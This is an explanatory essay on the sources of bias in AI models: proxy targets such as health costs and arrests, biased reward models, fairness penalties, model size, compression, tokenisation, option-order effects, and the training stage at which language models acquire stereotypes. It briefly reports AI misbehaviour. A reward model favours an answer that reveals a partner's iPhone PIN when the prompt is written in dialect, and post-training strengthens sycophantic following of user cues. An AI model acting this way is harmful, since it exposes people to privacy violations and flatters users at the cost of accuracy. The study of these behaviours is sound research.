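A less accurate model could be fairer. Suppose the two groups are equally large at every level of need, and the model's only input is each patient's level of need. It can't tell the groups apart, so it predicts the average cost, $850 per unit of need, and admits everyone with a need of about 11.8 units or more. If the developer adds last year's spending as an input, the model can distinguish patients who cost $1,000 per unit from those who cost $700. Its cost predictions become perfect, and the gap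 between the groups returns in full.

### When an accurate predictor makes decisions worse

Developers often take the "kitchen sink" approach and give a model every piece of information they have, on the assumption that useless predictors do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this can fail when the label is a proxy. Call the true outcome Y, the information the model already has X, and the predictor that the developer might add Z. Let Ŷ be the best prediction of the proxy from X and Z together. Adding Z changes the mean squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

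E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first term measures how far Z moves the predictions for people who are identical on X, and it can't be negative. The second measures whether those movements are towards the truth. If they are away from the truth, or unrelated to it, the error rises. In the example above, they were unrelated because last year's spending added no information about a patient's need beyond what the model's other inputs provided.

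If Z is a single predictor with a linear effect, the developer should leave it out when, among people with the same X, Z rises as the proxy rises but falls as the true outcome rises, or the other way round.

The paper's main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, and where people live has little effect on whether they commit crimes. Offences are more likely to lead to arrest where there are more police, so the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offences and will probably commit fewer in future. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise the risk score of the person who is less likely to commit a crime.

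Including the neighbourhood would help if it had a strong effect on crime itself. Extra information also generally helps if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise. A developer who wants to apply the rule therefore needs to know how the predictor relates to the true outcome, but nobody recorded that outcome. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the arrest example on 25,918 felony cases, they had to simulate who reoffended, and whether including the neighbourhood helped or hurt depended on their assumptions.

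Their medical test is more convincing because it measured illness directly. Using a privacy-protected version of the health-cost data, they trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also enrolled more Black patients. This remedy differs from deleting race, which the commercial software had already left out.

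### Changing the target

Predicting a different target addresses a bad label more directly than dropping predictors does. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the same hospital's data, each with a different target, and compared the 3% of patients each ranked highest. One target was "avoidable" costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
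|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. But as the first column shows, the selected patients accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme is supposed to save money.

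The manufacturer repeated the researchers' original analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers then suggested a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same predictors and fitting method, the new target reduced the excess to 7,758. The paper reports this as an 84% reduction, which matches the counts, though a Chicago Booth summary gives 86%.

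The better target is still a proxy, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it. Patients who rarely see a doctor will therefore look healthier than they are. If Black patients are more often undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the one the researchers measured.

Developers don't always have a ready comparison of candidate targets, and training a full model for each one takes time. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a quicker check called AEquity. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses records and then reconstructs them, on samples of increasing size from each group. It uses the way the error falls to estimate how many records it would take to learn that group, on a scale where each extra point means twice as many. If the Black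 and white patients whom a label marks as high-risk are equally hard to learn, the label has probably picked out similar people. The developer chooses the label with the smallest difference between the groups' estimates.

On the health-cost data, AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, half of them Black. With total costs as the label, the high-risk groups differed by 0.47, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

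This screening test is sensible, but I would trust it less on a new problem than on one where the answer was already known. A label that was equally wrong for both groups could pass, and a good label could fail if the groups really do fall ill in different ways. Among low-risk patients, a difference remained with all three labels. Gulamali and colleagues accept that if every available label is distorted, somebody has to pay experts to produce new ones.

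Hospital use, like cost, is a doubtful target for predictive models in medicine. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined whether four models that predict hospital readmission used an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. All four predicted hospital use, which depends on insurance, local resources and willingness to seek care as well as on illness. The researchers found no validation study that compared the models' performance for Black and white patients, so the checklist shows where bias could enter but not how much there is.

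### What language models are rewarded for

A language model has no column of correct answers for most of what people ask of it, so its developers use proxies throughout. In pretraining, the proxy is whatever people wrote next. Suppose sentences about a nurse continue with "she" nine times in ten and with "he" once. If the model gives "she" a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.9 × ln q − 0.1 × ln(1 − q)

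The loss is lowest, at 0.33, when q is 0.9. Setting q to 0.5 would raise the loss to 0.69. Training therefore penalises the model for departing from the pattern in the data, even if every sentence is true. Matching the pattern is fine for predicting text, but it can do harm when someone asks the model to assess a man who wants to become a nurse.

Later, many developers train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores r to fit their choices:

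P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters choose the more stereotyped of two answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of that training:

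new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β sets how much weight training gives the reward, and a large β can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the language model. If the model initially gives the two answers equal probability, training raises the probability of the stereotyped one to 60% when β is 1 and 88% when β is 5.

The formula also implies that an unbiased reward model preserves biases from pretraining. If "he" and "she" earn the same reward, nine-to-one odds in favor of "she" stay the same. To even them out with β at 1, the reward model would have to score the "he" version 2.2 points higher.

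### Biased reward models

Many reward models are biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models, on short passages with two possible continuations, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Of the 16 reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured stereotypes about occupations, while none leaned the other way on either. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven opposed it.

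Averages can hide these biases. The popular model Skywork-8B preferred the stereotype in about 51% of pairs overall, which looks neutral, but it did so in 64% of the pairs about gender and 43% of those about race, and the differences nearly cancelled out. The results also depend on the test. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations, but it preferred the gender stereotype in two thirds of the pairs in the other test.

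Reward models can also penalise a dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate 1,843 pairs of answers with known preferences, along with their prompts, into African American Language, their term for AAVE. The accuracy of 17 reward models fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

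All 17 models also scored the standard English versions higher. But when the researchers used tweets and speech by real AAVE speakers, paired with human translations, only six models scored standard English higher and nine scored AAVE higher. Some of the apparent bias against the dialect may therefore have been lower scores for clumsy machine translation. The second test also had a weakness, since the models had to score the texts without a prompt.

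Cues about the user can also bias reward models. Kumar, He and Markosyan (2025) found in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* that small changes to the beginning of a prompt shifted the models' preferences along racial and gender lines, across several public datasets and kinds of reward model.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it inherits some preferences from that model as well as learning from raters. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two together, and a gap with a third model family, Qwen, remained even then. The experiment measured general values,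 so it doesn't show that prejudice against social groups is as hard to train away, though it makes that more plausible.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test how training on biased scores affects a language model. The closest evidence comes from video generation. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic biases from human preference data to the reward models that judge images, and then to the video generators that developers tune with those reward models.

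Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) warns that every method of learning from preferences may amplify biases in them. DPO may still be less prone to some of these problems. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, models trained with DPO had gender-stereotype scores that clustered near zero.

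### Adding a fairness constraint

A developer who can't change the target can add a penalty for unequal treatment, so that training minimises

L(f) + λ × (gap between groups)

where L(f) is the usual error and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. Whether this helps depends on which gap goes into the formula, and the health-cost case shows how badly a reasonable choice can turn out.

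If the developer penalises differences in error rates between races, a perfect cost predictor won't change, because it makes no errors when measured against recorded costs. If the developer instead requires the software to select the same share of each race, Black patients would make up 11.9% of those selected, matching their share of the hospital's records but below the 17.7% that the biased software chose. Their share would fall because equal selection rates ignore how much sicker the Black patients in the sample were, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20 for white patients.

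The developer could penalise differences in illness between Black and white patients with the same score. That would address the actual problem, but it requires data on illness, and a developer with those data can usually predict illness directly.

Requiring equal selection rates makes more sense when the groups are alike and the labels are prejudiced, though the model may still pick the wrong members of the disadvantaged group. In a 2020 article, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe a similar limit for a lender that must approve equal shares of the disabled and non-disabled people who would repay their loans. If employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and the rule doesn't account for that. They propose modeling the causes explicitly, but concede that the data alone usually can't establish which causal model is right.

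*C2PO* (2025) lists several versions of preference training that aim to make language models fairer, including one that optimises for the worst-off group and one that uses specially written examples to penalise discrimination. These methods often need expensive labels for group membership or hand-picked examples. Adding altered copies of the existing preference data is cheaper, and it reduced the effect of racial and gender cues in experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

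Suppressing one bias can also make something else worse. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but the language model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth proved that a successful correction and a harmful one can look identical on the data used to check the reward model, even to someone who knows the true reward for every answer. Something similar may happen with stereotypes. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, the reward models that avoided stereotypes most strongly tended to give less weight to whether a continuation fitted the passage. One of them, InternLM2-7B, ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. With a more explicit instruction in the prompt, however, it chose the relevant sentence in about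 87%.

### Who chooses the target

The health system has to decide whether its programme is meant to save money or to treat the sickest patients, and the software's manufacturer can't settle that by comparing error rates. Cost data are easy to obtain because insurers already collect them. Measures of illness take medical expertise to design, and on the figures above, a programme that uses them reaches less of the spending it might reduce.

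For a language model, the developer makes the equivalent decision when it hires raters and tells them what counts as a good answer. Recruiting raters from more groups costs money, and the developer must still decide whose view prevails when they disagree. Outsiders can seldom judge how well the developer has made these choices because, as Mire and colleagues point out, there is little public information about who rated the answers in most preference datasets.

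## What do a model's architecture and size add?

A model can be biased even when its training data isn't. Its architecture and size can add to the bias, and so can the way developers shrink it after training, though several of these effects only make an existing problem worse. In June 2020, Twitter users argued over whether biased models always come from biased data, after a program called PULSE turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man.

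### The argument over PULSE

PULSE searches for a realistic face that, when shrunk, matches the pixelated one. Many faces match, so the photograph alone doesn't determine which one PULSE returns. PULSE relied on a network trained mainly on pictures of white people. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and predicted that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, replied that "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias".

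The online AI magazine The Gradient collected the exchange, and the two positions look closer than the tone suggests. LeCun later listed the features, architecture, objective and deployment as causes alongside the data. But he held that data were now the main cause, because modern networks learn their own features from raw pixels, whereas engineers used to design features by hand. He preferred to fix the bias by showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category. The researcher Alex Rubinsteyn answered that balancing the examples was also an algorithmic choice.

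LeCun was probably right that representative data would have helped PULSE most, but it might not have been enough. If 70% of the faces that fit a pixelated image are white, a program that always returns the most likely face will return a white one every time.

Part of the dispute was about blame. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, separates the question of where in a system a bias arises from the question of who is responsible for it. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The bias came from the rule, and the list of names had no errors to correct. Whether the boards were negligent is a separate question, which Stinson considers hard.

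The same paper discusses the British A-level grades of 2020, which a model assigned after the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams. The model tied each pupil's grade to the school's past results. If a school had never had an A*, none of its pupils could get one, however good their own work. On average, grades fell at state schools in poor areas and rose at fee-paying schools. The records covered every school, so collecting more of them would not have helped.

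### Too little capacity to go round

A model's capacity is the range of patterns it can represent, which generally grows with the number of parameters. When a model has too little capacity, training favours the majority, as it did when the bank used one formula for both salaried borrowers and farm workers. Stinson illustrates this with k-means, a standard method for sorting data into k clusters. It places k centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre.

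The centres are like clinics along a road. Fifty people live in a town at kilometre 0, fifty in another at kilometre 10 and five in a village at kilometre 20, and there is money for two clinics. The method puts one clinic at kilometre 0 and the other at about kilometre 10.9, for a total squared distance of about 455. The villagers travel about nine kilometres, and nobody else travels more than one. If the village had its own clinic and the two towns shared one at kilometre 5, the total would be 100 × 5² = 2,500.

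If 100 people lived in the village, the method would put a clinic there, and everyone in the towns would travel five kilometres. Balancing the data therefore changes who lacks a nearby clinic, while adding a third clinic would put one near everyone.

Large neural networks have far more capacity than this, but too little training time can have a similar effect. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) reports that networks learn difficult and rare features late. Stopping training early therefore reduces accuracy mostly on cases with those features. This complicates worst-group training, which often works only with early stopping.

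### Shortcuts

A model with enough capacity to learn the right pattern may still learn an easier one instead, which researchers call shortcut learning. Each training step changes the weights in a direction that lowers the error. A cue that is easy to detect and usually right lowers it sooner than a subtle one. Once the easy cue has removed most of the error, further training does little to teach the model the subtle one.

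Dombrowski and colleagues describe models that were supposed to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays but relied on the chest tubes doctors insert to treat it. Other models predicted pneumonia from the marks that portable X-ray machines in intensive care leave on the image. A model that relies on chest tubes can score well on patients already treated but fail on those who still need a diagnosis. If one social group waits longer for treatment, more of its X-rays will show no tube, and the model will miss more of the group's cases even if it has no information about who belongs to the group.

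Sometimes the group itself is the easy cue, and a doctor may want the model to use it, as with sex and heart disease.

### Bias amplification

Shortcuts can cause bias amplification, in which a model's predictions link a group and an outcome more strongly than its training data do. Suppose the training records list 60% of men and 40% of women as suitable for a job, and a model can tell men from women but has no other useful information. It is most accurate if it accepts every man and no woman, which is right 60% of the time but widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 100. A better model that can partly recognise suitability might accept 65% of men and 35% of women, a gap of 30 points.

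Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, measured it as

amplification = average over groups and outcomes of ± (predicted rate − rate in the data)

with a plus sign where the data link the group to the outcome and a minus sign elsewhere. The crude model scores 40 points and the better one 5. A model that accepted 60% of men and 40% of women would score zero, but it would still have the original 20-point gap. Some of the amplification comes simply from demanding a yes or a no. If the crude model reported probabilities of 60% and 40% instead, it would add nothing to the gap.

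Hall and colleagues randomly divided small pictures of clothes, animals and objects into two classes. They then created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, more often in one class than in the other (for example, 20% of the first class and 80% of the second). The network had to classify each picture, and inversion was an easy but unreliable clue.

The networks did not amplify bias when both classes had the same share of inverted pictures. When the shares differed, they consistently exaggerated the difference, except when inversion and class matched completely and the difference was already as large as it could be.

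Networks of medium capacity amplified bias least, while smaller and larger ones amplified it more. The researchers varied the networks' depth from 8 to 110 layers, as well as their width and how strongly training restrained the weights. They suggest that a small network has to rely on the easy clue, while a large one has room for both clues and uses inversion to make its predictions more confident. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so choosing the most accurate network would not have given the least amplification.

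Two further experiments support the shortcut explanation. In the first, the researchers swapped the roles, so the networks had to detect inversion and the object defined the group. The networks then weakened the bias early in training instead of strengthening it. In the second, the researchers blended a picture showing the class with a picture showing the group. The networks amplified the bias only when the group was easier to see than the class.

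These were two-class image classifiers, tiny by the standards of 2026, and the same V may not hold for language models. The practical advice is also harder to follow than it sounds, because a developer needs to know who belongs to which group to choose the settings that amplify bias least.

### What compression loses

Developers often shrink a finished model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning removes weights. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits (4 bits allow 16 different values, and 8 bits allow 256). Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one.

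In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, an early test of how compression affects different groups, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and by 6.3% for everyone else. Blond men made up just 0.85% of the training pictures, and the researchers concluded that compression preserves average accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases.

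Their other figures fit this conclusion less well. The 49.5% is a relative increase, from 0.93% to about 1.4%. A false positive here is a man without blond hair whom the network classifies as blond, and such men are not rare. Blond men were rare, but their miss rate rose by 8%, compared with 40% for blond women. However, the original networks already missed 63% of the blond men, so that rate had less room to rise. Total errors rose by almost the same proportion for men and for everyone else. The difference by age is clearer, with errors rising by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones.

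Studies of language models disagree about whether compression harms rare cases most. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested their accuracy on factual questions. Accuracy fell proportionally more for common facts than for obscure ones. In one lightly pruned model, 19% of the correct answers about obscure subjects became wrong, against 38–40% of those about better-known subjects. The pattern was weaker on a second set of questions. Singh and Dadwhal (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, found the opposite in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. After quantisation to about 2.6 bits per weight, all eight of the small models they compared lost the meanings of rare English words more than those of common ones. Models above roughly 3 billion parameters mostly kept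 them.

Quantisation has erratic effects on social bias. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 10 models with 50 quantised versions of them on 13 sets of questions. On some sets, between 13% and 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, although the average score did not change significantly. Answers the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change. That makes sense, because rounding the weights moves every probability a little, and a shift of two percentage points reverses a choice between 51% and 49% but not one between 95% and 5%.

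Larger models were no more stable in this study, but models using 8 bits were much more stable than those using 4. About 2% of the average bias scores changed significantly at 8 bits, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods.

Opposite changes in bias for different groups can also cancel out in the overall score. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, quantisation to 3 bits raised a model's preference for stereotypes by about 6 points in sentences about men and lowered it by about 4 in sentences about women, so the overall score hardly changed.

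The evidence is less clear on whether compression makes models more biased overall. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found slightly more stereotyping and unfairness, but less toxic language, in the answers that quantised models wrote. At 3 bits, a Llama model's bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 3.8 to 13.0, but its accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell from 63% to 43%, so few people would want to use it. A Qwen model's bias score stayed at 2.2. Hua and colleagues found that significant changes went in either direction about equally often. On this evidence, a developer can't assume that a compressed model has the same biases as the original, or predict which groups will do worse.

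The largest gap is between languages. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in several languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. The model still held much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. When it could no longer write an answer but could still pick it from a list, the correct first token had typically dropped to third or fourth in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. On a smaller set of questions, giving the model one worked example cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

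*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, may amplify any bias left in the large model after debiasing. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) warns that standard performance tests can miss such changes. In older experiments summarised by Marcuzzi and colleagues, distillation reduced bias but made the models less effective.

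Developers can also address fairness while compressing a model. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) adds a penalty for group bias to the quantity that a common quantisation method minimises, and reports a better trade-off between fairness and performance than the usual methods.

### Some languages need more tokens

Before training begins, a program called a tokeniser fixes the list of tokens a language model will use, usually by merging sequences of characters that often occur together in a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words get a token each, while words in other languages break into fragments. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this fragmentation among the reasons models perform badly in languages with little text, such as Amharic and Sepedi, since the fragments carry less meaning and are harder to learn from.

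Long sequences also give errors more chances to occur. Suppose pruning lowers a model's accuracy on each token of an answer from 99% to 95%. Accuracy on a one-token answer falls by the same amount. If the same answer takes five tokens in another language, and the errors are independent, accuracy falls from about 95% (0.99⁵) to 77% (0.95⁵).

Wen and colleagues found signs of this. When their pruned model failed on a question, they sampled ten more answers from it. At least one was correct for 59% of the failed questions in Swahili, but for only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. They suggest that languages that are harder to tokenise may lose more of the underlying knowledge. This is plausible, but languages also differ in how much training text they have. Training the same model on the same text with two different tokenisers would separate the two causes.

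### The order of the candidates

Language models can also change their choice when only the order of the options changes. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gave four models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was stronger. All four picked the stronger candidate significantly more often when that résumé came second. When given four résumés, the models were most likely to pick the strongest, but how likely depended on its position.

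In longer lists, the advantage seems to move to the front. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 options and found that models chose options near the beginning more often as the lists grew, although the right answers were spread evenly. This seemed to come mainly from the order of the options rather than a preference for particular option numbers. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) found that many models did better when the matching résumé was near the start.

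A preference for early options becomes a social bias when the order is related to group membership. In the US census figures that Stinson cites, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. An employer who gives a model a long alphabetical list of applicants could therefore disadvantage Asian applicants, even if the model ignores what their names suggest about ethnicity.

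The employer can shuffle the list, or run it in several orders and combine the results. Shuffling once removes the link with surnames but still leaves each applicant's chances partly to luck.

### What balanced data would leave

If a developer had a sound target and data in which no group was rare or linked to the outcome, bias amplification should largely disappear, as it did in Hall and colleagues' evenly split pictures. So should shortcuts that depend on group membership. But developers can only balance what they have recorded. For example, a hospital that has balanced its X-rays by sex and race may never have noted which ones show a chest tube.

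Even with balanced training data, a model too simple to fit every group would perform badly for some of them. Balancing only changes how the loss is divided among the groups. Compression would probably still change uncertain answers, since rounding affects the weights however the model learned them. Nobody in these studies trained a model on balanced data and then compressed it, so it's unknown whether compression would then harm all groups equally.

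Balanced text improves tokenisation only if the developer uses it to build the tokeniser. Adding Amharic text later trains the model more on the same fragments. Order effects don't depend on any difference between groups in the data. In *Can AI Judge You?*, swapping the order of two résumés changed the result even though the qualifications stayed the same.

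## At which stage of training do language models acquire their biases?

A developer who wants to remove a bias from a language model needs to know which stage of training produced it. Three recent studies seem to disagree. Two trace biases mainly to pretraining, while the third finds that a bias against older job applicants grows in post-training. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured.

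### Tracking stereotypes from the first step

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Nearly all came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two language model families whose developers publish their checkpoints. Early checkpoints are bad at answering questions and tend to keep choosing the same letter when given three options, so the researchers compared the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to paired sentences. In one pair, Italy is known for being full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

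The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, had these scores on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 sentence pairs:

| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 34.1% |
| 7% of the way through pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| End of midtraining | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 60.4% |
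| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Finished model | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 60.4% |

The overall score rose by 13.6 points, and 12 of those came in the first 7% of pretraining.

Changes in the scores during training are easier to interpret than the scores themselves. An untrained model has random weights and has learned no stereotypes, yet it scored 34% on age and 21% on religion, presumably because of quirks in the sentences, such as word length. A trained model that scores below 50% may therefore still have learned the stereotype. On religion, for example, the finished model scored 44%, more than twice the untrained model's score.

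Yahia and colleagues think models pick up stereotypes early because they learn them the same way as any other frequent pattern in text. To check, they sampled the models' training text and used pointwise mutual information to measure whether each group appeared more often with the stereotyped word or with the alternative. This measure was unrelated to the bias scores of untrained models. From step 2,000 onwards, the models leaned further towards the stereotype in pairs where the text did too, even after they controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This is a correlation, but it appeared only once the models had learned from the text, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

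Post-training left the overall score almost unchanged, partly because changes for different groups cancelled out. Between the end of midtraining and the finished model, the score for race fell by 3.7 points and the score for gender rose by 3.4. Other model families also showed small shifts in both directions. Post-training strengthened the preference for stereotypes about professions by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5. It weakened that preference by 9% in Llama 3.2, though this could be due to chance. Internal activations copied between the base and post-trained versions of each model had much the same effect as the receiving model's own.

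### Different text and different seeds

If stereotypes come from the pretraining text, changing the text should change them. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. All 25 favoured the stereotype on both of the study's sentence tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.7%.

The effect of each change was hard to predict. Removing Reddit text brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web collection and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

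The lowest score came from a recipe that used a classifier for educational text to keep 3% of a large web collection. It scored 52.0% on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 59.2% for the unfiltered collection, and was also about two points lower on StereoSet. The paper says little about this result, but the drop is the largest that any filter produced and far larger than the effect of post-training on the overall score.

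Some differences between models are due to chance. A random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. Across ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.94 points, while the score for physical appearance varied by 19.44. The small number of physical appearance pairs is enough to explain the wider spread, so the spread does not show that prejudice about looks is especially unstable. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 such pairs, so 19.44 points amounts to 14 pairs. If each model chose at random on every pair, with the odds set to match the average score, the gap between the highest and lowest of ten models would typically be about 18 points on 72 pairs and about 4 on all 1,677.

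The seed with the score closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, so a developer can't train ten models and keep the least biased one either. The seven-point drop from educational filtering is larger than the spread between seeds, which suggests that the drop is real. Still, the comparison used only one model for each recipe, and the spread comes from smaller models.

### Swapping the instruction data

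Following one model through training shows when a bias appears, but not whether a different second stage would have produced a different bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by swapping two models' instruction data, the example requests and answers that developers use in supervised fine-tuning.

They measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of some testing equipment it would allocate to a new procedure. In a second version, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. A model that names a higher share after seeing this irrelevant number shows the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model shows the bias that psychologists expect in people, a negative score means it shows the reverse, and zero means no effect.

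The two models were OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of OLMo 2, and Google's T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on the Tulu-2 instruction collection, and T5's developers had used Flan. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each collection three times, with different random seeds, to produce 12 models. If biases come from instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar bias scores, but if they come from pretraining, the similarity should be among models that started from the same pretrained model.

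The average scores for one form of belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is logically valid, fit the second pattern:

| | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

This example is clearer than most, because the researchers included that bias knowing the two original models differed on it. Across all 32 biases, models with different pretraining were on average 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, while models with different instruction data were only 4% further apart than models that shared it. The groups still overlapped a lot. On a standard measure of separation between groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028 and random groupings averaged 0.014.

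OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here means everything about a model before fine-tuning. The biases of six models that other developers had built from either Llama 2 or Mistral also grouped by base model. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike than OLMo and T5, which makes architecture a less likely explanation.

Results varied widely between individual fine-tuning runs. Three runs of OLMo on the same instruction data produced scores of −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias (giving too much weight to bad news). Anyone who tested only one fine-tuned model could have reported a strong effect or none.

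Pretraining seems to have "planted" the direction of each model's bias, but the bias appeared only with fine-tuning. OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on the belief test above before fine-tuning. After their developers' original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports something similar for biases triggered by a cue in the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer. Base models almost never followed these cues, but they already had a weak version of the corresponding internal signal, which post-training strengthened three- to fivefold.

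The swap provides little evidence about social bias. Stereotyping was one of the 32 biases, but its average score was between −0.06 and 0.02 for all four combinations, so there was hardly any effect to trace.

### Ten models choose between job applicants

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked at decisions instead of sentences. They gave each model a job vacancy and two applicants, all based on data on real vacancies and careers, and asked which applicant to interview. They then changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a Black or white man or woman aged 22–35 or 45–58, but kept the applicant's job title, degree and skills the same.

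The experiment covered 76 occupations, with ten vacancies in each. The researchers ran every version 20 times and put the altered applicant first in half of the runs to cancel out order effects. Each of the 20 models therefore made 121,600 decisions. These were the base and post-trained forms of ten models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

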